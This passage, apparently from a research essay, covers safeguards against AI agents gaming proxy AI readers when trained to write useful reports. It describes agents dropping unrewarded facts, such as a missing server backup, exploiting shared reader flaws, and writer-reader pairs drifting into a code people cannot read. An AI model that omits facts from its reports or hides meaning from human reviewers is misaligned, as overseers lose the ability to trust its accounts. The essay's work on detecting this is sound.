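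More recent evidence from people concerns rewriting rather than training. When Jiang and colleagues used a model to rewrite the agents' replies, human annotators rejected fewer of them, much as the proxy reader had predicted. But nobody had trained the rewriting model against that proxy over many rounds.

With enough training, a writer and a proxy reader could also replace ordinary language with a code that people cannot read. This could happen under a proposal associated with *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano and colleagues, 2021), which would reward reports for being useful to another AI.

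### Safeguards for training

Holding out whole question families is the easiest safeguard, because developers can run the test after every round. The results depend on what is held out. Hase and Potts found the limits of their method when they looked at general counterfactuals and negative hints. They would have seen excellent results if they had held out only new questions or new hints.

In the server example, a developer who keeps questions about omitted steps out of the reward would see the score on them fall from 50% to 0%. A fall is a stronger warning than a lack of improvement because it means the agent is dropping unrewarded facts to make room for rewarded ones. The developer could find out which families of questions depend on each other by repeating the training with a different family left out each time. Families whose scores improve even when left out need less attention than those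 whose scores fall.

A held-out family loses its value if developers use it to choose between models. If ten training runs have the same true score and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points, the best of the ten will appear about 3 points better than the average, which is more than the gain on general counterfactuals. Developers need one family for choosing a model and a second, unseen family for the final test, though neither can represent dangers that nobody has thought of.

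Changing the proxy reader protects against a different problem, which is text that helps only one reader. The readers should differ in strength, and developers should look at each result separately. In *Would this change your answer?*, an average over the five readers could have hidden the harm to the strong readers because the weak ones benefited. Retraining the reader between rounds, as Kirchner and colleagues did, makes it harder for a writer to keep using the same trick. But if all readers share a flaw, such as understanding jargon that people don't, the writer can exploit it in every round.

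Changing the reader doesn't fix missing questions either. The trained agent in the server example would score 0.67 with any competent reader, because every reader would get the same six questions. Held-out families and changing readers therefore complement each other.

Only trials with people can show whether a gain holds outside the system of models that produced it. These trials should measure what people get right, because in Wen and colleagues' study people's approval rose while their judgement got worse. They should also take place after training, because checking the proxy reader beforehand can't show which of its blind spots a model will learn to exploit. The two simple tests for programs matched people's judgements well, but training a model to pass them led people to accept more faulty programs.

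Cost limits how often developers can run such trials, and smaller effects cost much more to detect. A standard test with 80% power needs about 40 independent answers per condition to detect a rise in accuracy from 40% to 71%, and thousands to detect a gain of about two points, like the one on general counterfactuals. Developers can therefore confirm large gains on narrow question families fairly cheaply, but will struggle to confirm the small, broad gains that matter more for readers with unknown goals.

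The trial also needs questions beyond those in the reward. If people answered only the six rewarded questions about the server, their answers would confirm the improvement from 0.50 to 0.67 but wouldn't show that the reports no longer mention the missing backup. To detect that omission, the researchers would have to ask an engineer to decide from the report whether to wipe the old server, then compare that decision with the one the engineer makes after reading the full log and checking what the agent left undone.
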